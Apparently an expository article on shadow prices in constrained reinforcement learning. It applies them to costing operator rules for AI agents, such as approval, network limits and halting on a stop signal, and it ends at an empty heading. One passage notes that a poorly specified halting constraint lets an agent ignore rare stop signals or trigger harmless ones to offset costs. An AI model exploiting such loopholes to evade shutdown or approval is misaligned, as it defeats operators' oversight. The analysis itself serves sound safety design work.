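# Shadow prices in constrained reinforcement learning as a measure of what a restriction costs

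## Restrictions, multipliers and value gaps

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires some other quantity, such as a robot's motor torque or a factory's carbon emissions, to stay under a limit. This usually reduces the reward the agent can earn, and the mathematics of resource allocation can be used to calculate by how much. Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier, a number that under suitable conditions equals the limit's shadow price, which is the extra reward per unit that the agent could earn if the limit were relaxed slightly. Economists use the same number for the value of one more unit of a scarce resource.

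An operator can apply constrained reinforcement learning to rules for a software agent, such as asking for approval before certain actions, staying off most of the network, or halting on a signal. Each rule lowers the agent's performance by some amount, and the rule's multiplier is a candidate measure of that loss.

### The constrained problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. Its score is the expected discounted reward

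$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.95$ a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Write $J_C(\pi)$ for the same discounted sum with $c$ in place of $r$. The problem is then

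$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

Here, a restriction means a cost function together with its limit. The restricted optimum $V(d)$ is the highest expected reward the agent can reach when the limit is $d$.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy may exceed $d$ on one occasion if it stays under on others. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with an instantaneous constraint, which has to hold at every step. Their examples include torque limits on robot arms, where one breach can ruin the hardware. The limit on the average becomes a hard prohibition when it is set to zero and costs are never negative, because the expected total can then be zero only if the probability of incurring a cost is zero.

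Because the limit applies to an average, the best policy may also have to randomise, whereas without a limit some deterministic policy is always optimal. Randomising is needed when one deterministic policy exceeds the limit, another leaves part of it unused, and only a mixture uses exactly what is allowed.

### Writing an operator's rule as a cost

The framework allows any cost function, but it is hard to choose a sensible limit $d$ on a discounted sum of arbitrary penalties. Working with video-game characters, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by using indicator costs, which are 1 on any step where a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Dividing the discounted total by the sum of the discount weights turns the limit into a frequency between 0 and 1, so a designer can directly specify "at most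 1% of steps".

The same recipe covers the three operator rules.

| Operator's rule | Cost on a single step | Meaning of a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask approval | 1 if the agent takes a consequential action without approval | Unapproved actions on at most 1% of steps |
| Limited network access | 1 if the agent contacts an address off the approved list | Off-list contacts on at most 1% of steps |
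| Halt on a signal | 1 if the stop signal is on and the agent does anything except halt | Ignored signals on at most 1% of steps |

In all three, the state must include the relevant fact (whether approval has arrived, whether the signal is on), because the cost can depend only on state and action. The network rule could also count megabytes sent, and its limit would then be a volume of data.

The halting rule limits ignored signals as a fraction of all steps, not of the steps with a signal. If the signal is on in one step out of a thousand, an agent that ignores every signal still stays within a 1% limit. An operator who wants the agent to obey 99% of signals has to assign a cost of 0.99 to each ignored signal and −0.01 to each obeyed one, and set the limit to zero. But each obeyed signal then offsets a little of the cost of ignoring others, so an agent able to trigger harmless signals would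 benefit from doing so.

### The multiplier as a charge

The usual way to solve a CMDP folds the limit into the objective. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the resulting function, the Lagrangian, as

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$. The multiplier is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost. At $\lambda=3$, an unapproved action that incurs one unit of cost is worth taking only if it brings in more than 3 extra units of reward.

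The restriction has no effect at $\lambda=0$, while at a very large $\lambda$ the agent avoids the cost almost regardless of how much reward it gives up. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, some policy that maximises the penalised reward also solves the original problem. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ over all policies. Any policy within the limit has $J_C-d\le 0$, so its $L$ is at least its $J_R$. This makes $g(\lambda)$ an upper bound on $V(d)$, and $\lambda^*$ is the value of $\lambda$ that minimises this bound.

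### A slope and a height

$V(d)$ never falls as the limit $d$ grows, because loosening the limit takes no policy away from the agent. It rises until $d$ reaches the cost the agent would incur without any restriction, then stays constant.

The shadow price at $d$ is the slope of the curve at that point, in reward per unit of cost. The optimal-value gap is the height from the curve up to the plateau, in plain reward:

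$$\text{gap}(d)=V(\infty)-V(d).$$

When several restrictions apply, $V(\infty)$ is the optimum with only this one removed. A restriction binds on the rising part of the curve, where a small relaxation would raise the optimum, and is slack on the plateau. Wherever the curve has a single slope, that slope equals $\lambda^*$; the proof belongs with the theorems.

A restriction's shadow price can be a poor guide to the total loss it causes. An exercise in Lee's (2026) lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, is to minimise $(x-3)^2$ subject to $x\le a$. For $a$ below 3, the best choice is $x=a$, the multiplier (the shadow price) is $2(3-a)$, and the loss compared with having no limit is $(3-a)^2$. At $a=0$, the shadow price is 6 and the loss is 9. Multiplying the shadow price by the three units of relaxation needed to eliminate that loss predicts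 a gain of 18, twice the true figure. As Lee warns, a shadow price is only reliable for small changes.

In the same exercise, when $a=3$, the solution is exactly at the limit but the multiplier is zero, because the solution would be the same without the limit. So a restriction does not necessarily bind when an agent's measured cost equals its limit.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calculates both the value gap and the shadow price for a sequential problem, a simulated factory that chooses each day how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy. Each unit costs 2 to produce and emits 3.0 tons of CO₂ with dirty energy, and costs 5 and emits 0.5 tons with clean energy. Without a carbon limit, the best discounted profit is 273.0. Rawat caps discounted emissions at 31.35 tons, 30% of what the unrestricted optimum emits, and solves the problem exactly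 by linear programming. Profit falls to 186.4, so the value gap is 86.6. The shadow price is 1.20 per ton.

Moving one unit of production from clean to dirty energy saves 3 in cost and adds 2.5 tons, so the price is 3 divided by 2.5, or 1.2 per ton. The cap removes about 73 tons, and 73 times 1.2 is roughly 88, very close to the true gap. The price is a fair guide to the whole loss here because, unlike in Lee's exercise, the curve is almost a straight line between the cap and the plateau. The shape of the curve can't be determined from the price alone.

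### One letter, three quantities

Most learning algorithms don't know $V(d)$ and cannot solve for $\lambda^*$. They search for it while the policy is still training. The common rule, dual ascent, measures the current policy's cost and moves the multiplier in proportion to the overshoot:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big\},$$

where $\hat J_C(\pi_k)$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. It goes up when cost exceeds the budget and can come down when the policy turns cautious.

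This means that papers write $\lambda$ for at least three different things, and only one of them is a shadow price by construction.

The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ depends only on the rewards, the costs, the limit and the environment's dynamics, not on any training run. The 1.20 in the factory example is an optimal multiplier.

A trained multiplier is the value the algorithm holds during or after training. Rawat also used dual ascent to train a Q-learning agent (Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state) on the capped factory. Its multiplier settled at 1.40, 16.7% above the exact price, with almost no spread over ten random seeds, so the runs agreed closely on a wrong value. The policy emitted 28.4 tons and earned 178.4.

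In larger problems the multiplier may not settle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) report in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that it oscillates and overshoots, so the agent breaks its limit during training. To counter this, they add damping terms from control engineering to the multiplier's update.

A fixed penalty is a number the experimenter picks before training and doesn't change. It takes the place of $\lambda$ in the formula $r-\lambda c$, but it isn't determined by the limit $d$. Tessler and colleagues tried several fixed penalties on simulated robots that had to keep average motor torque below 25%. With a penalty of 0.1, the one-legged Hopper averaged 15.7%, but the Swimmer averaged 32.8%, above the limit. A penalty of 100 reduced the Swimmer's torque to 2.4%, with a reward of 11.7. The learned multiplier brought it to 24%, with a reward of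 72.7.

Choosing several penalties at once is harder still. Roy and colleagues tried every combination of seven weights per rule for a character that had to reach a goal while facing a marker, staying out of lava and not running out of energy. With two of the rules, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that both complied and performed well, but with all three rules, none of the 343 did. The shape of the curve gives one reason to expect such trouble. Where $V(d)$ is nearly straight, as in Rawat's factory, a penalty slightly below 1.2 favors dirty energy and one slightly above it favors clean energy, so a tiny change in the penalty moves emissions from one end of the range to the other.

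A fixed penalty can also reflect the experimenter's tolerance for lost return more than anything about the restriction. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight penalties between 0.3 and 1,000 and selects the one with the fewest violations among those that do not clearly reduce the return. In a grid-world task called DarkRoom, this rule selects 0.3, the lowest value tested. That value is not the restriction's shadow price, because the rule excludes any penalty that clearly reduces the return.

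### Why anyone wants a measure

Work on controlling AI agents began with something closer to a switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes what it takes to be a leading version of the problem, in which the agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with shutdown requests in specified circumstances, and argues that existing technical solutions carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Perez (2026), writing from a legal perspective in *The Law of Stop*, considers the red button a poor model of stopping because someone has to decide what can be interrupted, who may do it and on what evidence. Halting an agent at one point may also leave its activity running elsewhere.

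Restrictions of this sort come in degrees. An operator can demand approval for every action or for one in fifty, and can open ten network addresses or ten thousand. Choosing among them calls for some estimate of what each one costs, and shadow prices look attractive because training with dual ascent produces a multiplier for every limit at no extra expense. (They measure only the cost side, and only in the agent's own reward. What a restriction is worth in harm avoided is a separate matter.)

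Differences in units make it hard to rank restrictions by their multipliers. In *CLAUSE* (2025), an agent searches a knowledge graph under separate budgets for edges, interaction steps and tokens, and each optimal multiplier is interpreted as the gain in accuracy per unit of its budget. Counting tokens in thousands instead of singly would make the token multiplier a thousand times larger without changing the agent. Value gaps avoid this problem because they are all measured in reward, but they can miss the effect of overlapping restrictions. If an approval rule and a network block forbid exactly the same upload, removing either one alone gains nothing, so both gaps are zero however much reward the two restrictions together take away. A ranking based on trained multipliers also requires them to be stable from run to run and close to the optimal ones.

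A limit on expected cost either binds or doesn't, but a binding limit may rarely change the agent's action. Its shadow price can still be high. Suppose a single stop signal arrives in one episode out of a thousand, and ignoring it would earn the agent 50 extra units of reward. Without discounting, a hard prohibition on ignoring signals creates a value gap of 0.05 per episode, which almost any operator would call negligible, but the shadow price is 50 per ignored signal. If the signal were ten times rarer, the gap would shrink to 0.005 and the price would stay at 50.

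## Theorems on when a multiplier equals a marginal cost

The optimal multiplier is the value of $\lambda$ that minimises the upper bound $g(\lambda)$, and the shadow price is the slope of $V(d)$. The two differ for some constrained problems, but they agree for an ordinary CMDP because a change of variables turns the search for a policy into a linear program.

### From policies to a linear program

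Searching over policies is awkward because rewards don't average. If one averages the action probabilities of two policies in every state, the new policy's expected reward is usually not the average of the two rewards, since each action also changes which states the agent reaches later. The problem is therefore not convex, and the standard duality theorems don't apply to it directly. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, get around this by working with the occupation measure, which is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

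$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Multiplying each entry of $\rho_\pi$ by its reward and summing gives $J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)$, and the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$ gives $J_C(\pi)$. Both are linear in $\rho_\pi$.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupation measure. Visits to a state must equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from everywhere else:

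$$\sum_a \rho(s',a)=\beta(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',$$

where $\beta$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. These equations are also linear, and they are enough. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, restate the result from Altman's book: every policy produces a solution of the equations, and every solution comes from a policy, which one recovers by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$. So the CMDP amounts to maximising $\sum r\rho$ subject to $\sum c\rho\le d$ and the flow equations.

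In a made-up example used in the rest of this section, an agent is assigned at the start to deploy software (probability 50%), upload files (25%) or read (25%), and it keeps that assignment. At each step of a deployment or an upload, it either asks for approval or acts without it, and acting without approval has a cost of 1. Asking earns a reward of 5 per step, as does reading. Acting without approval earns 9 per step in a deployment and 6 in an upload. At $\gamma=0.95$ the discount weights sum to 20, so deployments account for 10 expected discounted steps and uploads for 5.

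An agent that always asks earns 100. Each unapproved step adds 4 in a deployment but only 1 in an upload, so the best policy uses its allowance on deployments first:

$$V(d)=\begin{cases}100+4d & 0\le d\le 10\\ 140+(d-10) & 10\le d\le 15\\ 145 & d\ge 15.\end{cases}$$

### Concavity, strong duality and supergradients

The curve in this example gets flatter as the limit loosens, and the linear program shows that this always happens. Take two limits $d_1$ and $d_2$, with optimal occupation measures $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and mix the measures with weights $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. The mixture satisfies the flow equations, so some policy produces it. That policy's cost is at most $\mu d_1+(1-\mu)d_2$ and its reward is exactly $\mu V(d_1)+(1-\mu)V(d_2)$. The best policy at the mixed limit must do at least as well, so

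$$V\big(\mu d_1+(1-\mu)d_2\big)\ \ge\ \mu V(d_1)+(1-\mu)V(d_2).$$

This is the definition of a concave function. Paternain and colleagues prove it for continuous states and actions. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for finite problems with several restrictions at once. (They write restrictions as lower limits on a utility, so their signs are the reverse of those used here.)

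Strong duality means that the smallest of the upper bounds $g(\lambda)$ equals $V(d)$. By Theorem 1 of Paternain and colleagues, this holds whenever the per-step rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (the Slater condition). With finitely many states and actions, the Slater condition is unnecessary, because linear programming duality guarantees an optimal multiplier as long as some policy meets the limits.

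The link to the slope is Lemma 2 of Ding and colleagues. Restated for upper limits, a multiplier $\lambda$ is optimal at $d$ exactly when

$$V(d')\ \le\ V(d)+\lambda\,(d'-d)\quad\text{for every limit } d'.$$

A number with this property is called a supergradient, the slope of a straight line that touches the curve at $d$ and never passes below it. If $\lambda$ is optimal, then strong duality gives $g(\lambda)=V(d)$, so every policy satisfies $J_R(\pi)\le V(d)+\lambda(J_C(\pi)-d)$. Applying this to the best policy with cost at most $d'$ gives the inequality. Conversely, if the inequality holds, then the Lagrangian is at most $V(d)$ for every policy, so $g(\lambda)\le V(d)$. Since $g(\lambda)$ is always at least $V(d)$, the two are equal and $\lambda$ is optimal.

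Where the curve has a single slope, only one line fits, and the optimal multiplier is the shadow price. At a kink many lines fit, and their slopes form the price interval. The example has a kink at $d=10$, where every number from 1 to 4 is an optimal multiplier. Relaxing the limit slightly from there gains 1 per unit, and tightening it slightly loses 4 per unit. A solver can correctly return 2.5 at this kink, even though neither change has a value of 2.5 per unit.

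The kink at $d=15$ is more misleading because relaxing the restriction there gains nothing, yet every number from 0 to 1 is an optimal multiplier. A positive optimal multiplier therefore doesn't prove that relaxing a restriction would gain anything.

Concavity also means that a restriction's shadow price never rises as its own limit loosens. Ding and colleagues use this to choose limits. The operator specifies a cost for relaxing each requirement, with each further unit costing more than the last, and the algorithm relaxes the requirement until its shadow price equals the marginal cost of relaxing it. In one of their simulations, a robot had to patrol two areas for minimum times that no policy could achieve, while maximising its time in a third. The algorithm relaxed the minimums and produced a policy that covered all three areas. Without the relaxation step, its policy neglected the third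 area altogether.

### The gap, large changes and a ceiling on the price

If the price is the slope, the optimal-value gap is the area under it. Writing $d_0$ for the smallest limit at which the restriction is slack,

$$\text{gap}(d)=V(d_0)-V(d)=\int_d^{d_0}\lambda^*(u)\,du .$$

The choice of multiplier at a kink doesn't matter, because a single point contributes nothing to an integral. In the approval example at $d=4$, the agent is 6 units short on deployments, at a shadow price of 4, and 5 units short on uploads, at a shadow price of 1, so the gap is $6 \times 4 + 5 \times 1 = 29$. The integral also matches the loss in Lee's exercise, where integrating the shadow price $2(3-a)$ from 0 to 3 gives 9.

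Dividing the gap by the distance $d_0-d$ gives the average price between $d$ and $d_0$. For Rawat's factory this is about 1.18 per ton, just below the price at the cap. A training run at one limit can give only the price there, not the prices at the other limits in the integral.

The supergradient inequality bounds the missing part. For a looser limit $d'>d$, it becomes $V(d')-V(d)\le\lambda^*(d'-d)$, so the shadow price times the relaxation is at least as large as the true gain. At $d=4$, the estimated gain from removing the restriction is 4 times 11, or 44, but the true gain is 29. For a tighter limit $d'<d$, the inequality becomes $V(d)-V(d')\ge\lambda^*(d-d')$, so the shadow price times the tightening is at most the true loss. At $d=12$ the shadow price is 1, so the estimated loss from tightening the limit to 2 is 10. The true loss is 34, because the agent has to give up most of its unapproved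 deployments.

An operator who uses the current shadow price to estimate the effect of a large change therefore overestimates the gain from lifting a restriction and underestimates the harm from tightening it. The same inequality holds when several limits change together. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) derives it from the dual linear program, showing that relaxing several limits can gain at most the sum of each shadow price times the amount its limit is relaxed.

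The inequality also limits how high a price can go. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and set $d'=J_C(\bar\pi)$. Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^*\ \le\ \frac{V(d)-J_R(\bar\pi)}{d-J_C(\bar\pi)} .$$

The upper bound on the multiplier is the reward lost by using the cautious policy instead of the restricted optimum, divided by the cautious policy's slack. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) gives this kind of bound for ordinary CMDPs and notes that a strictly feasible policy is usually known in practice. Ding and colleagues prove a version for their relaxable limits that bounds the sum of the multipliers and uses the smallest slack as the denominator.

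For an approval rule, the obvious cautious policy is to ask every time. In the example at $d=12$, asking every time earns 100 and the restricted optimum is 142, so the price, which is 1, can't exceed $(142-100)/12 = 3.5$. At $d=4$ the ceiling is $16/4 = 4$, which is exactly the price. An operator can compute this ceiling by measuring two policies, without relying on a multiplier from training. But the ceiling is useful only when there is some slack. As the limit approaches the lowest attainable cost, the denominator goes to zero, and for a hard prohibition the set of optimal multipliers has no upper bound.

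These results do not depend on discounting. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses strong duality to analyse how the optimum changes with the cost budget when the agent maximises its long-run average reward. It assumes that the problem is strictly feasible and that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

### Why the price moves in steps

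In Lee's exercise, the shadow price falls smoothly as the limit loosens. In a finite CMDP with one restriction, it stays constant over a range of limits and then drops, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and every occupation measure is a mixture of theirs. If we plot each deterministic policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis, $V(d)$ is the upper edge of the points' convex hull, which consists of straight segments.

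The approval example has four deterministic policies. Always asking has cost 0 and reward 100, skipping approval only for uploads has cost 5 and reward 105, skipping it only for deployments has cost 10 and reward 140, and never asking has cost 15 and reward 145. The uploads-only policy lies below the edge, because an equal mixture of always asking and skipping approval only for deployments also has cost 5 but earns 120. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) gives the weights for such a mixture. If a budget $b$ falls between neighbouring points with costs $c_1 < c_2$, the optimum puts weight $(b-c_1)/(c_2-c_1)$ on the point with cost $c_2$.

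With one restriction, some optimal policy is deterministic in every state except one, where it chooses between two actions with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$. With $K$ restrictions, some optimal policy needs at most $K$ such randomisations. In the case of one restriction, changing $q$ changes the expected cost, and Zadorojniy and Shwartz show (Corollary 11) that every policy obtained this way is optimal for the limit it exactly meets.

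The proof, in their Theorem 8, also shows why the multiplier doesn't change. A linear program assigns each state and action a number $v(s,a)\ge 0$, the penalised reward the agent would lose by taking that action there. A policy is optimal if it uses only actions with $v(s,a)=0$ and meets the constraints. Changing $q$ introduces no new actions, so the old multiplier and values of $v$ also prove that the new policy is optimal under the new limit. Zadorojniy and Shwartz argue this for costs that must equal a target, then extend the optimality result to upper limits by a separate argument.

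In the approval example, for any limit $d$ between 0 and 10, the best policy always asks for approval for uploads and skips approval for deployments with probability $d/10$. At $d=10$ this probability reaches 1. Any further allowance goes to skipping approval for uploads, and the shadow price drops from 4 to 1.

The shadow price does not indicate how close the next drop is. It is still 4 at $d=9.9$, only 0.1 away from the drop. It is also hard to estimate numerically there. For multipliers between 1 and 4, the dual function in the example is $g(\lambda)=140-0.1\lambda$, which falls only from 139.9 at $\lambda=1$ to 139.6 at $\lambda=4$. An algorithm that gets within 0.3 of the best value, an error of about 0.2%, could therefore return any multiplier in that range.

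Theorem 3 of Paternain and colleagues guarantees that dual ascent brings $g(\lambda)$ into a neighbourhood of the true optimum. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the step size, how well the policy class can approximate arbitrary policies, and how accurately the learner maximises the penalised reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the multiplier is close to $\lambda^*$, and near a kink the two may be far apart.

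### Changes in the starting point and the environment

Without restrictions, a single policy is optimal from every starting state. This fails under a restriction because the limit applies to an average over starting states, and the agent can use more of its allowance where doing so earns more reward. Tercan and Ozay illustrate this with a simulated pendulum that must balance upright on an energy budget. A policy optimised for starts near the top needs very little energy there, so it can use large torques elsewhere, and it exceeds the budget when most episodes start elsewhere. Tercan and Ozay drew 100 starting distributions at random. The policy optimised for starts near the top stayed within its limits and within 0.01 of the optimum on 33% of them, compared with 51% for a policy optimised for a uniform start and 1% for one optimised for starts at the bottom.

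Prices depend on the mix of assignments in the same way. Suppose uploads replace some of the deployments in the approval example, while the agent's rewards, the rule and its limit of 8 stay the same. As long as deployments make up more than 40% of assignments, they can use all 8 units and the price is 4. Just below 40%, the leftover allowance goes to uploads and the price is 1.

A dual solution computed for one starting distribution still gives an upper bound on the optimal value for any other, because the starting distribution appears in the objective of the dual linear program but not in its constraints. If deployments fall to 25% and uploads rise to 50%, the old multiplier of 4 gives a bound of 132, while the true optimum is 123.

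Tercan and Ozay measured how loose this bound is on 100 randomly generated CMDPs, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. The median excess over the true optimum was 0.014% for moderately different starting distributions and 0.297% for the most different. On the pendulum it was at most 0.004%. The bound is probably looser on many real tasks, because when states are randomly connected, where an agent starts soon has almost no effect on where it is. In the approval example the agent keeps its first assignment forever, and the excess is 7%.

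Tercan and Ozay also state a theorem, adapted from earlier work on perturbed optimisation problems, that bounds the change in the multipliers by a constant times the change in the starting distribution. They state it for changes of any size, but it can't hold across a kink, where an arbitrarily small change makes a multiplier jump. For example, moving from just above 40% deployments to just below takes the multiplier from 4 to 1. The bound is safe only while the optimal policy keeps using the same actions.

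Shwartz and Altman (1991) examined the other parts of the model, also using a linear program. They give conditions under which the optimal value varies continuously with the discount factor, and they obtain the long-run average problem as the limit when the discount factor approaches 1. They also analyse small changes in the transition probabilities and per-step costs, which matter when these are estimated from data. Continuity of the value only partly carries over to the shadow price, because when concave curves converge, their slopes are guaranteed to converge only at points where the limiting curve has a single slope. A slightly wrong model of the environment therefore gives a slightly wrong shadow price for most values of the constraint limit, but possibly a very wrong one near a kink.

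### Where the equality weakens

The argument so far lets the agent use any policy, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall by a number $\varepsilon$, chosen so that for every policy the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total in each state. Let $D_\theta$ be the smallest value of $g$ when the maximum runs only over the network's policies. With one restriction, their Theorem 2 is

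$$V(d)\ \ge\ D_\theta\ \ge\ V(d)-\big(B_r+\lambda_\varepsilon B_c\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest per-step reward and cost, and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. At $\gamma=0.99$, with rewards and costs of at most 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a multiplier of 10 allow an error of 11, when no policy can earn more than 100. Restrictions with high prices get the weakest guarantee.

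Paternain and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent could reach its goal over a safe bridge or a shorter, unsafe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they maximised the penalised reward exactly, the duality gap was effectively zero. When they made the agent treat blocks of neighbouring cells as a single state, the gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. They also caution that most networks in use can't approximate arbitrary distributions over actions, because these networks output only a mean action and sometimes a variance.

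The theorem compares $D_\theta$ with $V(d)$, but both may be far from what a poor policy class can achieve within the limit. Suppose the agent in the approval example cannot randomise, perhaps because its operator always deploys the most probable action. At $d=4$ the only deterministic policy within the limit is to ask every time, which earns 100. The dual optimum is still 116 and the multiplier is still 4, because for any multiplier some deterministic policy maximises the penalised reward. The multiplier is the slope of $V$, which this agent can't attain at $d=4$, and relaxing the limit from 4 to 4.5 gains the agent nothing.

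The equality can also fail for an agent with every policy available, if the restriction has to hold under model uncertainty. In a robust constrained problem, the designer doesn't know the exact transition probabilities and requires the restriction to hold for the worst case in some set of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state counterexample. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in the home state, but must spend a discounted total of at least $\rho$ steps in the other state (here $\rho$ is a required level, not an occupation measure). One action keeps it at home. The other keeps it at home with probability $p$ and otherwise sends it to the other state for one step, where $p$ can be anything between $\underline p$ and $\overline p$.

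For the reward, the worst case is $\underline p$, when the agent leaves home most often. For the requirement, the worst case is $\overline p$, when it leaves least often. A single policy therefore has two occupation measures, one for each worst case, and the linear program breaks down. With $\kappa=(1-\underline p)/(1-\overline p)$, the true optimum and the dual optimum are

$$\text{true}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\kappa\rho}{1+(\kappa-1)(1-\gamma)\rho},\qquad
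\text{dual}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\kappa\,\frac{1+(1-\overline p)\gamma}{1+(1-\underline p)\gamma}\,\rho .$$

If $\underline p=\overline p$, the true and dual optima are equal. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 between them for $\underline p=0.25$, $\overline p=0.75$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\rho=1$. That figure is wrong, because no policy can guarantee more than $\rho=2/9$ with the other parameters at these values, and at $\rho=1$ the formulas put the true optimum above the dual optimum, which weak duality rules out. The counterexample still holds at $\rho=0.1$, where the true optimum is 1.727 and the dual optimum is 1.755, a gap of 3/110.

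That gap is under 2% of the optimum, but the error in the multiplier is larger. With these parameters the true cost of the requirement is $3\rho/(1+\rho)$, so its marginal cost falls from 3 at $\rho=0$ to about 2.0 at the maximum of 2/9. The optimal multiplier is 27/11, or about 2.45, at every level in between, which is 18% too low at one end and 22% too high at the other. Because the marginal cost falls as the requirement tightens, the reverse of what happens in an ordinary CMDP, multiplying the multiplier by the size of a relaxation no longer bounds the resulting gain in a known direction.

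Ma and colleagues note that other researchers have proved strong duality for robust problems by allowing a different set of policies. They also point out that a duality gap doesn't by itself rule out convergence to the right policy. Their own algorithm avoids multipliers by switching between improving the reward and correcting whichever constraint violation the policy currently has. It may find a good policy, but it doesn't produce a shadow price, so the operator can only compare the reward between runs with and without the restriction.

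A similar problem arises when the restriction applies to the highest cost along a trajectory instead of the discounted total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a duality gap can then remain even under the Slater condition. The highest cost isn't linear in the occupation measure, so the mixing argument for concavity fails. When the transition probabilities are known, an operator can sometimes restore the linear program by rewriting "never above this level" as an indicator cost with a limit of zero. But no policy can be strictly feasible under a limit of zero, so the multiplier has no guaranteed bound.

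## Exact calculations that rank restrictions

An operator deciding which of two restrictions to loosen can compare their shadow prices or their optimal-value gaps. The two measures can rank the restrictions in opposite orders, even in a model small enough to solve by hand. Changing a limit slightly or using a different unit of measurement can also reverse the ranking by shadow price.

### Two restrictions, two rankings

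Suppose an office agent handles 160 tasks a day. In 100 of them, acting without approval would earn extra reward: 5 units in each of 10 tasks, 1 unit in each of 40 and 0.2 units in each of 50. In each of the other 60 tasks, making a network request would earn 2 extra units. Restriction A limits the expected number of unapproved actions per day, and restriction B limits the expected number of network requests per day. No task needs both an unapproved action and a network request, and later rewards are not discounted.

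The best policy uses each allowance on the most valuable tasks first. Suppose A allows 9 unapproved actions and B allows 5 requests. One more unapproved action would gain 5 and one more request would gain 2, so the shadow price is 5 for A and 2 for B. Removing A would add one action worth 5, forty worth 1 and fifty worth 0.2, so its gap is 55. Removing B would add 55 requests worth 2 each, so its gap is 110, twice that of A, even though A has the higher shadow price.

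Each ranking is correct for a different decision. An operator willing to relax one limit by a single unit gains more reward by relaxing A, but an operator willing to abolish one rule gains more by abolishing B. Relaxing A by $k$ units gains $4+k$ (for $k$ from 1 to 41), and relaxing B by $k$ units gains $2k$. A is therefore better to relax by fewer than four units, the two are equal at four, and B is better beyond that.

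If the operator raises A's limit from 9 to 11 actions a day, A's price drops by 80%, from 5 to 1, while its gap shrinks by only 11%, from 55 to 49. A's price is now below B's price of 2, so the prices rank B above A, as the gaps do.

At a limit of exactly 10, A's curve has a kink, and any number from 1 to 5 is an optimal multiplier. B's shadow price of 2 lies inside that interval, so the ranking depends on which optimal multiplier the solver returns for A. A ranks first if the solver returns 5 and second if it returns 1, and both values are correct.

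Prices also depend on the units used. If each request transfers 10 megabytes and the operator counts B in megabytes, its limit becomes 50 and its price becomes 0.2. A then ranks first by price at all three limits, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed and B's gap is still 110. Measuring both restrictions as a fraction of steps, as Roy and colleagues do, would give the prices a common denominator, but an unapproved action would still be a different kind of event from a network request.

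### Buying and selling prices

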